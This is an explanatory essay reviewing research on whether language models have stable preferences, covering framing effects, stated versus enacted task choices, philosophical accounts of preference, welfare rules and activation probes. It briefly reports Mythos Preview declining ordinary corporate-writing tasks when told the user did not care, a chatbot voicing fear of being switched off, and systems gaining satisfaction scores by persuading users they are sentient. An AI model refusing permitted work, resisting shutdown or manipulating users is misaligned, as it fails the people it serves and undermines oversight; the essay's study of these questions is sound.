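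At equal output lengths, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference grew with capability, correlating with a general index of model ability at 0.83 among the nine models that always reason first and at 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second figure is not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. But all the tedious tasks have answers that can be wrong and none of the creative ones do, so a model that avoided long lists because they offer more chances for error would behave the same way. Tedious tasks without correct answers, or creative ones with strict rules, would help separate these explanations.

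In a second experiment, the models chose between questions, mostly from the question-and-answer site Quora, and answered the one they picked. They chose requests to explain concepts or solve technical problems more often than requests for ethical judgements or recommendations. The gap between the most and least popular types was typically more than 600 Elo points, enough to give the most popular type a 97% chance of being chosen over the least popular. A question's rating was 310 points lower if an honest answer would be unwelcome, so it would be chosen over an otherwise equal question only about 14% of the time.

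Nearly every model preferred "leisure" questions, as Wang and colleagues call them, to any other type. To make these, they let models write about anything they liked and had another model invent questions that would lead to such texts. Models might therefore prefer these questions for their topics, which were mostly contemplative, or because the answers come easily. The leisure questions were also the only type written by a model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could explain the results.

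The third experiment used tasks from real occupations, taken from an OpenAI benchmark called GDPval. Scientific and technical work ranked near the top and real estate at the bottom. The models agreed with each other less about these tasks than about the questions. The median correlation between their rankings was 0.53 for economic sectors and 0.79 for types of question.

#### Going round in circles

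If a model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, its preferences form a cycle and can't be put in an orderly ranking. Wang and colleagues found that cycles among the Quora questions were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67), which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' result for stated choices.

Position effects can produce cycles by themselves. If a model always takes the first option and the order is random, each comparison is in effect a coin toss. Three coin tosses have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of triples will be cyclic. Some of the position effects were huge. When two occupational tasks were equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first one listed by odds of 257 to 1.

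Wang and colleagues removed the effect of option order from the ratings by estimating a fixed advantage for the first option alongside the value of each task. But they counted cycles in the raw choices, which still include this effect. When they left out the models with the strongest position effects, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened slightly to −0.60 on the Quora questions. On the occupational tasks, it was only −0.25 and no longer distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but it leaves open whether, on the occupational tasks, capable models have more orderly preferences or are just less affected by position.

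Cycles also occur by chance when options are nearly tied. The more capable models had stronger preferences on average, so they would have fewer cycles even if their underlying rankings were no more consistent.

These experiments show that models consistently tend to choose some tasks over others, but they don't test framing, because each used a single set of instructions. The disease problem could easily be adapted into a test where the model has to do the work its choice leads to. A model facing 60 temperature conversions could choose between being spared 20 for certain and a one-third chance of being spared all 60. In the loss version, the first option would be described as having to do 40 for certain.

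### What models say and what they do

Economists have long distinguished between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose, and they usually trust the actual choices more because people have to live with the results. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for a similar gap in models. They asked models 23 general questions about principles, each phrased ten ways, and compared the answers with the models' choices in concrete scenarios.

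The average deviation between how often a model endorses a principle in general terms and how often it follows that principle in the scenarios was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, a model that always endorses a principle in general terms but follows it in only 63% of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.37. The gap can also go in the other direction.

Many of these deviations aren't contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who must choose between Veronica, who has average looks and earns $90,000, and Flora, who is very attractive and earns $70,000. A view about what people generally do doesn't commit anyone to a particular choice in Peter's place. Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its scenarios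 involves sacrificing two.

Wang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the scenarios, such as the swerving car and Peter's date, were also hypothetical. The study therefore compares general stated choices with specific ones, and the phrase "revealed preferences" in its title is an overstatement.

#### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came closer to comparing what models say with what they do. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each model move between four virtual rooms containing letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Each model had ten sessions per condition.

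With nothing else at stake, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 55% of its letters from its favourite room and Claude Opus 4 chose 42%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Both therefore acted in line with what they had said. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not, choosing only 26% from its favourite room.

Tagliabue and Dung then added coin costs and rewards. In one condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room full of criticism cost 2. In another, the models earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for the critical one. Opus 4's share of favourite letters fell from 42% to 36% with costs and 33% with rewards, while Sonnet 4's fell from 55% to 28% and 25%. Sonnet 3.7 spent most of the reward condition collecting coins.

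Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share of about 25% still indicates a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much. This is doubtful, because the coins bought only entry and the models started with 200, enough for ten visits to the most expensive room. One payment also let a model read as many letters as it liked. In free exploration, Opus 4 read only about 11 letters per session, so the cost hardly restricted it. The change in behaviour may reflect how models respond to a score more than how strongly they prefer a topic.

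In a separate experiment, Tagliabue and Dung tested whether irrelevant changes affect models' self-reports. They gave the models a wellbeing questionnaire of 42 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. When they told Opus 4 to put its answer in a block of computer code, its total rose from 178 to 204, or about 0.6 points per statement. When Sonnet 3.7 first had to judge an unrelated dialogue between two unhappy people, its total rose by 43 points, or about one per statement. Other changes had no significant effect, such as telling Sonnet 3.7 to use the code block.

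Within each condition, the answers were consistent from run to run, so repeating the questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. Tagliabue and Dung did not apply these changes to the rooms experiment, so it is unclear whether what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 said would still match what they did if the changes were made there.

#### When the harmful tasks are left out

How well a model's stated choices match its actions may depend heavily on which tasks it is offered. When Anthropic used the casual paraphrase and Mythos Preview only stated its choice, the resulting task ranking had a correlation of at least 0.73 with the ranking from enacted choices. But the 3,600 tasks included requests for help with sabotage, harassment and hacking, which every model ranked at the bottom. A model that reliably rejects such tasks in both settings will show some agreement even if its other preferences are unstable.

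Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the welfare of AI systems, assessed two earlier versions of Mythos Preview for the same system card. The model's stated task preferences were largely consistent with each other, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it would choose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

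Eleos's finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview chose difficult tasks more consistently than earlier models. Eleos tested earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and probably different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone runs both procedures on the same version and the same tasks, it is unclear whether the model's stated preference for complex work affects what it does.

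Instructions can also hide a preference. Eleos found that Mythos Preview would write upbeat corporate prose without complaint when instructed to. But when told the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, which it did not do with other everyday tasks.

#### The comparison with people

People's stated preferences also differ from their choices. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to stated answers reflecting ideals and what is socially acceptable. A person might claim to prefer documentaries and then watch a quiz show. Mythos Preview's professed liking for creative and complex work, as Eleos describes it, fits the direction of that pattern, but the size of the gap can't be compared with people's because none of these experiments gave people the same tasks. Wang and colleagues list the lack of a human baseline among their limitations.

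The reason for trusting people's enacted choices may also apply poorly to models. Choosing the longer of two boring jobs is informative when a person does it because they give up an afternoon. A model that chooses 160 conversions over 80 produces more text, but nobody knows whether that is a burden to it in any sense. Enacted choices are still the better guide to what a model will do at work.

People can show both framing effects and preference reversals even when their choices have real stakes. There is no corresponding evidence for models, because in the experiments on gain-loss framing and preference reversals, models only stated their choices. The experiments in which models acted on their choices did not describe the same outcomes as gains in one version and losses in another.

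## Does inconsistency show that a model has no preferences?

The framing effects and preference reversals in language models suggest a short argument that models have no preferences at all:

1. A preference requires a ranking of options that survives redescription.
2. Models' rankings do not survive redescription.
3. Therefore, models have no preferences.

The second premise is true of some rankings and probably false of others. Llama 4 Maverick's choices changed a great deal with the wording, but the two options were closely matched. It would be surprising if the same rewording made it choose saving 200 people over saving 600 for certain. Results like Maverick's suggest that a model has no settled preference between some options. Concluding that it has no preferences at all would require showing that its rankings are inconsistent for nearly all options.

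The first premise treats a standard for good preferences as part of the definition of a preference. Someone who violates description invariance may have no preference, or may have one and be irrational. Which is true depends on what a preference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Four accounts of preference

On the simplest account, preferring A to B means being disposed to choose A when both are available. Dispositions can depend on circumstances. A model may be disposed to choose the sure programme when the options are described with "saved" and the gamble when they are described with "die", and both dispositions are real. Frame dependence makes such preferences less general, because we can't infer the model's choice under one wording from its choice under another.

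Even this account requires some invariance. A model that always picks the first option is disposed to choose a position in the list, whichever option is there. To count as preferring option A, the model has to keep choosing A when A moves to another position. The first premise is therefore right that a preference requires some invariance, but wrong to require that a ranking survive every redescription.

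A more careful version connects dispositions to beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this account, a change of wording could alter a belief without changing the desire. For example, if a model interprets the numbers in the disease problem as minimums, it may switch programmes even though it wants as many survivors as possible both times. Switching for this reason is not evidence against a stable desire.

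The philosopher Daniel Hausman sets a higher standard in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He defines a preference as an overall comparative evaluation, which ranks one option above another based on everything the chooser considers relevant. If replacing "saved" with "die" changes the verdict, although the chooser doesn't think the wording matters, then the chooser neglected something relevant in at least one of the two verdicts, and that verdict wasn't an overall evaluation. The chooser may still have overall evaluations of other pairs of options.

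A model can also change its choice without changing how it evaluates the options. In Payne's military scenarios, o3 usually worked out that the options were tied, then took more risk in the versions framed as losses. If its written reasoning counts as its evaluation, the evaluation stayed the same and the story only affected how o3 broke the tie. It may not count, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

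Interpretationism, a view that goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, ties having preferences to how well they explain behaviour. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) put it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge such a hypothesis by its accuracy, its power (whether it yields predictions in many circumstances that can be specified independently) and how easily one can derive the predictions.

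Saying "the apple wants to fall" is easy but doesn't help us predict anything, because nobody can tell when an apple will want to fall without watching it fall. Saying "she wants coffee" predicts that she will buy a cup, that she won't want more after several, and that she may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behavior more accurately, but it would be hopeless to work with. Desires also don't have to explain everything a person does. Shivering and slips of the tongue need a biological explanation, but people still have desires.

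On this account, frame dependence makes a single ranking less accurate. An interpreter can restore some accuracy by including the frame in the hypothesis, for example that the model avoids risk when options are framed as gains and takes risks when they are framed as losses. This makes predictions only slightly harder to derive. But if every prompt needed its own ranking, the interpreter couldn't use the hypothesis to predict the model's choice on an untried prompt.

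The evidence may point to something between a single consistent ranking and no preferences at all. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), several underlying rankings predict one model's repeated choices better than a single ranking does. A few rankings could still explain many of the model's choices, especially if an interpreter can predict which one a prompt will bring out.

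The January 2024 version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper gave a stricter definition, under which the hypothesis must also include the claim that the system is rational. If rationality includes description invariance, every framing effect would then count against having preferences, in people as well as models. The published definition omits the rationality requirement.

Representationalists hold that wanting A more than B means having an internal state that represents the outcomes and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for representation in models strong. One of their examples is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Classifiers trained on its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But a model could represent the board without wanting to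 win, because wanting also requires the right dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have these dispositions inconclusive.

For a representationalist, whether frame dependence counts against a model having a preference depends on where in the computation the wording takes effect. If the model forms the same comparison of the programmes under both wordings, and something later overrides it, the preference exists but the choices don't reliably reveal it. If "saved" and "die" lead the model to form opposite comparisons, it has no single preference between the programmes. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from choices alone. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. They also doubt that a state can count as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably across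 prompts, and the same doubt applies to desires.

Of the four accounts, then, only Hausman's supports something like the first premise, and only for one pair of options at a time.

### The parity reply

People violate description invariance too, and people have preferences. So violating it can't be enough to show that a chooser has none.

Most framing experiments show each person only one version, but McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. Among the 53% who passed a comprehension question, 71% chose the sure programme under gain wording and 55% under loss wording, and about 20% showed the framing effect individually. Few would conclude that this fifth have no preferences. The others may have answered more consistently than they would have if the questions had been asked separately, because they could remember their first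 answer.

Humans also choose inconsistently and still have preferences, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model has none. This comparison doesn't show that a model has preferences either. A coin has no preferences, but choices made by tossing one can also change when the same options are described differently.

Even with people, though, enough inconsistency about a topic is a reason to think that they have no preference about it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people answered the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their later answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones, which suggests that many of them had no stable attitude to report.

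Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, holds across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person actually chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes. A preference that changes with the wording could still show the other three. Identifying genuine preferences matters in practice, because when they removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

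### Local failures and pervasive ones

A defender of the original argument can answer that people are inconsistent only on some questions. Someone who switches programmes in the disease problem still prefers health to illness and coffee to dishwater, however the options are worded. If a model's choices change with the wording on every subject, comparing it with people is misleading.

Lederman and Mahowald accept this principle. They think some local inconsistency is compatible with having beliefs, but that it matters how widespread and deep the inconsistency is. If a model gave radically inconsistent answers to every question, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

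*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a failure that is widespread among models. It gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict, with 20 runs per description. The paper describes the two versions as logically equivalent. The models, which couldn't communicate with each other, chose option B in 4.3% of runs when the text emphasised the risk to the individual and in 68.8% when it emphasised cooperation.

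This result shows many models failing on one problem, so it doesn't establish that any single model fails on many problems, as the objection requires. The problem is also unusual because it involves a threshold vote, where the best choice depends on what the other voters do. A model that expects the others to have read the same cooperative text has some reason to expect them to cooperate, and so to cooperate itself. The wording could therefore change the model's beliefs about the other voters without changing its preferences.

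*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) is more relevant to the objection because it concerns values in general. It found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in longer ones. This is a serious problem for inferring a model's values from a questionnaire. But a long answer can include considerations that a short one leaves out, and a person's essay might also express different values from their questionnaire answers.

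Other evidence suggests that the inconsistency is limited, and that wording matters most when a model's preference is weak. Models' choices between gambles seldom conflicted with the prices they put on them when one gamble was plainly better, and their broad rankings of outcomes stayed much the same across writing tasks. The effects of option order and of yes-or-no answers are also largest when a model is close to evenly split.

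This evidence is also limited, because framing experiments usually use closely matched options and so can't show how often rewording reverses a strong preference. Claude Opus 4.6's choices on welfare interventions were split almost evenly, but a large majority favored the interventions when Anthropic's welfare team was mentioned. A model without a clear preference in one setting can therefore appear to have a strong one in another.

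A direct test would draw pairs of options at random from a long list, reword each pair several ways, and record how often the choice reverses for weak and for strong preferences. Two choosers might each reverse on 20% of the pairs. If one reverses only when the options are nearly tied, but the other also reverses when choosing between saving 600 people and saving 200, only the second chooser's reversals fit the claim that it has no preferences. People would have to answer the same questions, as Ford and colleagues suggest for their own test.

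#### Two ways to explain instability away

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the worry that instability shows a model has no preferences. The first is that each session with a model produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess in one session wants to win and has no interest in the poem that an agent in another session is writing. On this view, if an agent that reads "saved" and an agent that reads "die" choose differently, they disagree with each other, and neither is inconsistent.

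This reply can explain away any inconsistency between sessions, so it needs evidence that a model's choices are consistent within a session. Researchers could test this by having a model make many related choices in one session. The reply also implies that preferences are very short-lived and that "what Claude prefers" could vary between sessions, just as "what the students prefer" could vary between students.

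The second reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it differently in different conversations. This explains the effect of mentioning the welfare team fairly well. It explains the disease problem less well, because the user presumably wants good advice under either wording. To explain that case, one would have to assume that the word "die" signals a user who would like the gamble, and then check whether this holds for other problems.

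Systems that carry out long tasks provide better evidence of goals, because they plan, test their work and revise it when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user supplies the goal, each session typically starts without memory of earlier ones, and the behaviour comes from several layers of training and instructions that may not form a unified set of goals.

### Can it be rational to switch?

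The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022) that some framing effects are rational, whereas both sides so far have assumed that they are failures of some kind. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the commander of the Greek fleet in Aeschylus's tragedy. The fleet is stuck in port, and the goddess Artemis demands that he sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before it can sail. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, yet he ranks that act above the alternative under the first description and below it under the second.

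Bermúdez doesn't think Agamemnon is confused, because each description brings out something that matters, and a person who could see the act in only one way would understand the situation less well. As McKenzie and colleagues summarise his view, a rational chooser facing such a conflict must be able to take up several perspectives and think critically about how they differ.

In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) finds the case unconvincing, partly because it includes too little discussion of whether the descriptions are equivalent. If they aren't, different responses to them show nothing about framing or rationality. The example is open to this objection, since "following Artemis's will" mentions a divine command and "murdering his daughter" doesn't.

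One can also describe Agamemnon's attitudes without any conflict in his overall ranking. He ranks the sacrifice higher when he considers only his public duty and lower when he considers only his duty as a father. Neither ranking takes everything into account, and he may not yet have one that does. If he doesn't, then in Hausman's terms he has two partial evaluations and no preference.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to treat the description as part of what he chooses, so that killing as obedience and killing as murder are different options. But if every change of wording creates a new option, nobody can violate description invariance.

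Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, defend some framing effects on the simpler ground that a rational person's preferences can have gaps. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. McKenzie and colleagues give an example in which items are scored on two qualities, and the chooser cares somewhere between two and three times as much about the first quality as about the second. An item scoring 5 and 5 is then better than one scoring 4 and 6, because its extra point on the first quality is worth at least two points on the second. Compared with an item scoring 4 and 7.5, it is better only if that extra point is worth more than 2.5 points on the second quality, and the chooser's values aren't precise enough to determine this. The chooser can pick one item under one wording and the other under another without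 making a mistake, because neither choice goes against those values.

A gap of this kind differs from indifference. If someone is exactly indifferent between A and B, any small improvement to A should make them prefer A, whereas with a gap, the two can remain unranked even after A gets slightly better.

This suggests an experiment on a model that chooses the sure programme under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. The experimenter raises the number of people the sure programme saves from 200 to 210, then 220 and so on, and lowers the deaths in the loss version to match. If the model was exactly indifferent at 200, it should choose the sure programme under both wordings at 210. If it keeps switching until the number reaches 300, its choices depend on the wording over a wide range. The experiment can't show whether that range is a gap in the model's values or a strong bias, but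 its width would show how many extra lives saved the wording can override.

It is unclear how far these defences extend to the standard experiments. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez doesn't explain simple risky-choice framing in this way, but *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* (Żuradzki, 2022) argues that rational framing may extend to many of the classic experiments. Many participants don't think their inconsistent answers are a mistake. In a 1993 study by the psychologist Deborah Frisch, between 31% and 53% of the people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently did not agree that the versions called for the same answer. When McKenzie and colleagues gave participants arguments for and against treating the versions alike, the participants' opinions hardly changed.

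Bermúdez's defence is hard to apply to the existing results on models, because Agamemnon considers both descriptions and knows that they refer to the same act. A model that reads "saved" in one request and "die" in another hasn't compared the two descriptions. To test for this kind of framing, an experimenter would have to show the model both descriptions, check that it recognises them as equivalent, and see whether it still values the outcome differently and can explain why. The defence based on gaps doesn't require this awareness, so it could apply to the existing results.

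Switching can still do harm when choices add up, because two choices can each be reasonable but together leave the chooser worse off. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of money decisions, most people picked a combination that was worse than another available combination, whatever happened.

### What survives every frame

Economists use people's choices to judge which policies would make those people better off, which seems impossible when the choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule that doesn't require finding a person's true preferences. The rule ranks A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, in any admissible frame. A frame here is any circumstance of the choice that isn't part of the options, such as the wording, the order of the list, or the time of choosing.

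Suppose a model can do one of three tasks, A, B or C. Under one wording, it ranks A over B over C, and under another, B over A over C.

| Tasks available | Choice in frame 1 | Choice in frame 2 | What the rule concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | No ranking |
| A and C | A | A | A above C |
| B and C | B | B | B above C |
| A, B and C | A | B | A or B is acceptable, C is not |

The model's top-ranked task depends on the frame, but it never chooses C when it could have A or B. Someone who wants to respect its choices can therefore rule out C but has no basis for favouring A over B. When the model has a complete ranking in each frame, as here, the rule counts one task as better than another exactly when the model ranks it higher in every frame.

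Bernheim and Rangel prove that if we know what a person would choose from every finite set of options, the resulting comparisons never form a cycle, however erratic the choices are. They also prove that any rule that makes more distinctions will sometimes rank another available option above the one the person chose in an admissible frame.

The rule needs adjusting for language models because their answers are partly random. If a model picks A over B in 99 of 100 runs in every frame, the rule, read strictly, still leaves the two unranked because B is sometimes picked. A natural adjustment is to rank A above B if the model picks A in more than a set share of runs in every frame.

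That share must be high enough to rule out cycles. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Two thirds of the time, it chooses A over B, and it chooses B over C and C over A equally often, which makes a cycle. If each run follows some ranking, at most two of these three choices can occur in any run, so their shares add up to at most 200%. The shares therefore can't all exceed two thirds, so any threshold above two thirds rules out cycles among three options. For ten options, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 90%.

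### Who decides which frames are admissible?

The rule's result depends on which frames are included. In the example, adding a third frame in which the model ranks C over A over B would leave no two tasks ranked, because for every pair the model would then prefer each task in at least one frame. Removing frame 2 instead would give the complete ranking A, B, C. Adding frames can remove comparisons but never add them, and a model can receive any text, including an instruction to choose C. If every possible prompt counted as a frame, probably no comparisons would remain.

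The first step is to separate the frame from the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision on the chooser's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which the person chooses is a circumstance of the choice, so it is part of the frame. By this test, a task's length is part of the option, while its position in the list is part of the frame.

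Some cases are harder to judge. A promised change may be more likely to happen when the question comes from Anthropic's welfare team, so the choice may not be quite the same as in the neutral version.

Next, one has to decide which frames to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel's best candidates for exclusion are frames in which the chooser misunderstands the options. For example, some American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This mistake doesn't show that they want to be run over. An experimenter could test a model's comprehension by asking, in a separate request with the same wording, how many people survive under each programme, and exclude any wording for which the model answers incorrectly.

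When two wordings of a question produce conflicting choices, asking the person or model which wording best captures what they want may not resolve the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, made in its own frame. The answer to the follow-up question may also depend on its wording, and asking a further question raises the same problem.

Going with the preference that most frames produce doesn't work well either, because there is no natural way to count frames. Anyone can write a thousand paraphrases of the wording they favour. A rare frame may also be the best one, for example if no other frame presents the options clearly.

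People with a stake in the result will often make these decisions. A developer chooses the questions and may also have to pay for whatever the model turns out to prefer. Researchers would limit the influence of such interests by fixing the list of frames before collecting any answers. They would also limit it by giving a reason for each frame they exclude and reporting the results with and without that frame, so that others can see how much depends on a disputed frame.

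Bernheim and Rangel accept that in extreme cases, such as severe dementia, all of a person's choices may be suspect. They suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. It is unclear whose choices could be used in place of a model's. Another model may share its faults, and a person may have quite different interests.

### Respecting a model's preferences

Anyone who wants to respect a model's preferences should therefore give the most weight to choices that stay the same across a reasonable range of wordings, orders and contexts. An aversion to helping with sabotage or harassment is a good candidate, since every model that Anthropic compared ranked such tasks at the bottom. Where the choice changes with the framing, there may be no preference to respect, and either option is acceptable. Letting the model choose at the time would do no harm, but its choice shouldn't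 become a general policy.

Claude Mythos Preview's choices about its own situation illustrate the difference. It preferred a welfare intervention to being helpful in a minor way 59% to 91% of the time, depending on the version of the question. With a threshold of 90% in every frame, the rule is inconclusive. The model would seem to want these changes strongly if you quoted only the highest figure, and nearly indifferent if you quoted only the lowest. The percentages can't show whether the versions with added information are better questions, so that claim needs an explicit argument.

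Whether a model's preferences deserve respect is a separate question. The rule is a way of interpreting choices that already matter, and economists assume that people's choices do. Goldstein and Levinstein note that on one important view, harming someone means frustrating their desires, but that harm may also require consciousness. A model could rank options the same way under every admissible frame and still have no welfare to protect.

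## Would a human-like pattern show that models have human-like preferences?

Inconsistent choices don't show that a model has no preferences. When the inconsistencies resemble people's, it is tempting to conclude that models have preferences and form them as people do. The argument goes like this:

1. Models show the human pattern of framing effects and preference reversals.
2. In people, this pattern comes from constructing preferences while answering.
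3. Like effects have like causes.
4. Therefore, models form preferences as people do.

The first premise holds for the direction of most of these effects, but less often for their size or for how they respond to changes in the task. Even when the size matches, the underlying behavior can differ. Bose measured anchoring with an index that is 0 if a number mentioned beforehand has no effect and 1 if estimates follow it completely. The human figure is about 0.49. The model gpt-oss-120B scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.95 on questions about invented quantities. These scores average 0.48, almost the same as the human figure, but people give some weight to the number and some to what they half know, and the model did not do this on either kind of question.

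The second premise is uncertain because psychologists still disagree about what causes framing effects in people. If people switch programmes because they take "200 saved" as a hint, their preferences between outcomes may be quite stable. A model that shared this process would resemble people in how it interprets wording rather than in how it forms preferences.

The argument usually fails at the third premise. Inferring similar causes from similar effects works well between two people because they are built alike, and it can work between very different systems if few other causes would produce the effect. Neither condition holds for a person and a language model. They are built differently, and developers trained the model to continue text in which people display these same effects. The premise therefore fails whenever a model could produce the pattern by copying. Copying is easiest with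 famous experiments, but it is possible with any pattern that is common in human writing.

### How much the likeness counts

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone starts by giving a 20% chance to the hypothesis that a model forms preferences by a human-like process, and 80% to the hypothesis that it imitates human answers in some other way. The human-like process would produce the familiar pattern with probability 0.8 and imitation would produce it with probability 0.7. After seeing the pattern, the probability of a human-like process is

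(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22

so it has risen from 20% to only about 22%.

Suppose the experimenter uses new material, for which a human-like process would produce the human pattern with probability 0.6 and imitation would produce it with probability 0.2. Seeing the pattern then raises the probability of a human-like process from 20% to about 43%. The pattern is less likely under both hypotheses than in the first case, but it is better evidence because the ratio between the two probabilities is 3 to 1 rather than 8 to 7. If the pattern fails to appear, the probability of a human-like process falls to about 11%.

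Running the familiar test a thousand more times, or on ten more models, doesn't let us multiply by the ratio of 8 to 7 for each new result. If one model learned the pattern from human text, the others probably did too, so imitation would explain all the results.

### The gaming problem

In *To know if we’ve created sentient AI*, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch (2023) describe a similar difficulty in judging whether an AI system is sentient, meaning capable of feeling. They call it the gaming problem. Scientists who study animals look for markers of pain, such as nursing a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. Andrews and Birch accept these as evidence in an octopus or a crab, which has not learned from human text how a creature in pain behaves. They don't accept a chatbot's statement that it fears being switched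 off. The statement would be good evidence of fear if a person made it, but the chatbot's training text is full of people describing their fears, and of information about which descriptions other people believe.

Gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Large Language Models and the Gaming Problem* (Birch, 2024) gives the example of robotic patients at Imperial College London, which show pained expressions when pressed so that trainee doctors learn how hard to press. Such an expression is a good sign of pain in a person, but in the robot it shows only that the designers linked pressure to a programmed face.

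Combining many markers doesn't solve the problem. With animals, researchers reason that a long and varied list of markers would be unlikely without sentience. But a system trained on human text may have learned to show every marker on the list. Birch compares this to companies that meet every criterion for being environmentally friendly without caring about the environment. He adds that a perfect score may count against a company, because an honest one would probably not match an imperfect list so exactly.

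If a model's framing gap on the disease problem were exactly 50 points, it would match the famous 1981 result but be about twice the average human gap. That would suggest that the model had learned the published figure. A gap of 25 points that shrank when the options were fully described would be closer to how people typically respond.

Birch worries partly about systems that gain something, such as higher satisfaction scores, by persuading users that they are sentient. This pressure is weaker for framing effects than for talk about feelings. Hardly anyone judges whether a chatbot has a mind by whether it gambles when the outcomes are described as deaths, so developers and users have little reason to reward that behaviour, though copying alone is enough to weaken the evidence.

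One proposed solution is to keep the relevant text out of the training data. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains that this may be impossible for consciousness, because a model trained without any language about consciousness presumably couldn't understand the test, and a model trained with it could be copying. This is less of a problem for framing, because a model needs to understand "saved", "die" and "one-third probability" to answer the disease problem, but doesn't need to have read about Tversky and Kahneman. Developers could remove descriptions of framing experiments and still have a competent model, but they couldn't remove every passage in which someone chose differently because of how the options were worded. A model could therefore still have learned the pattern from text without forming preferences as people do.

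### Could imitation build the mechanism?

A defender of the argument can reply that a model may imitate human choices and also have a human-like process behind them. Children pick up many of their tastes by copying their parents, and those tastes are still their own. A model that has to predict human choices across millions of varied situations might do best by learning to weigh considerations as people do. Similarly, Birch thinks we should take a system's possible sentience seriously if the system turns out to have recreated the relevant kind of computation during training, without anyone designing it to.

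The reply is a reason to start with a higher probability than 20%, but it doesn't make the familiar pattern better evidence. Someone who starts at 50% ends up at only about 53% after seeing the pattern, because the likelihood ratio is still 8 to 7. To support the reply, researchers have to look for the mechanism itself.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, predicted the preferences of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, from their internal activations. They repeatedly offered each model two tasks from a pool of 6,000, let it choose which to complete, and fitted a utility to every task. They then trained a probe, a fixed weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A similar probe that used a separate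 system's encoding of the task text did worse, so the topic of a task doesn't fully explain the result.

Gilg and colleagues also added instructions such as "you adore cheese", and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed in step with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95).

The probe's weights define a direction in the activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. In Gemma, they added this vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other's. The model then chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they swapped the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This result is much cleaner than that of Huang and colleagues, who tried to remove biases and found that random directions worked nearly as well as the learned ones.

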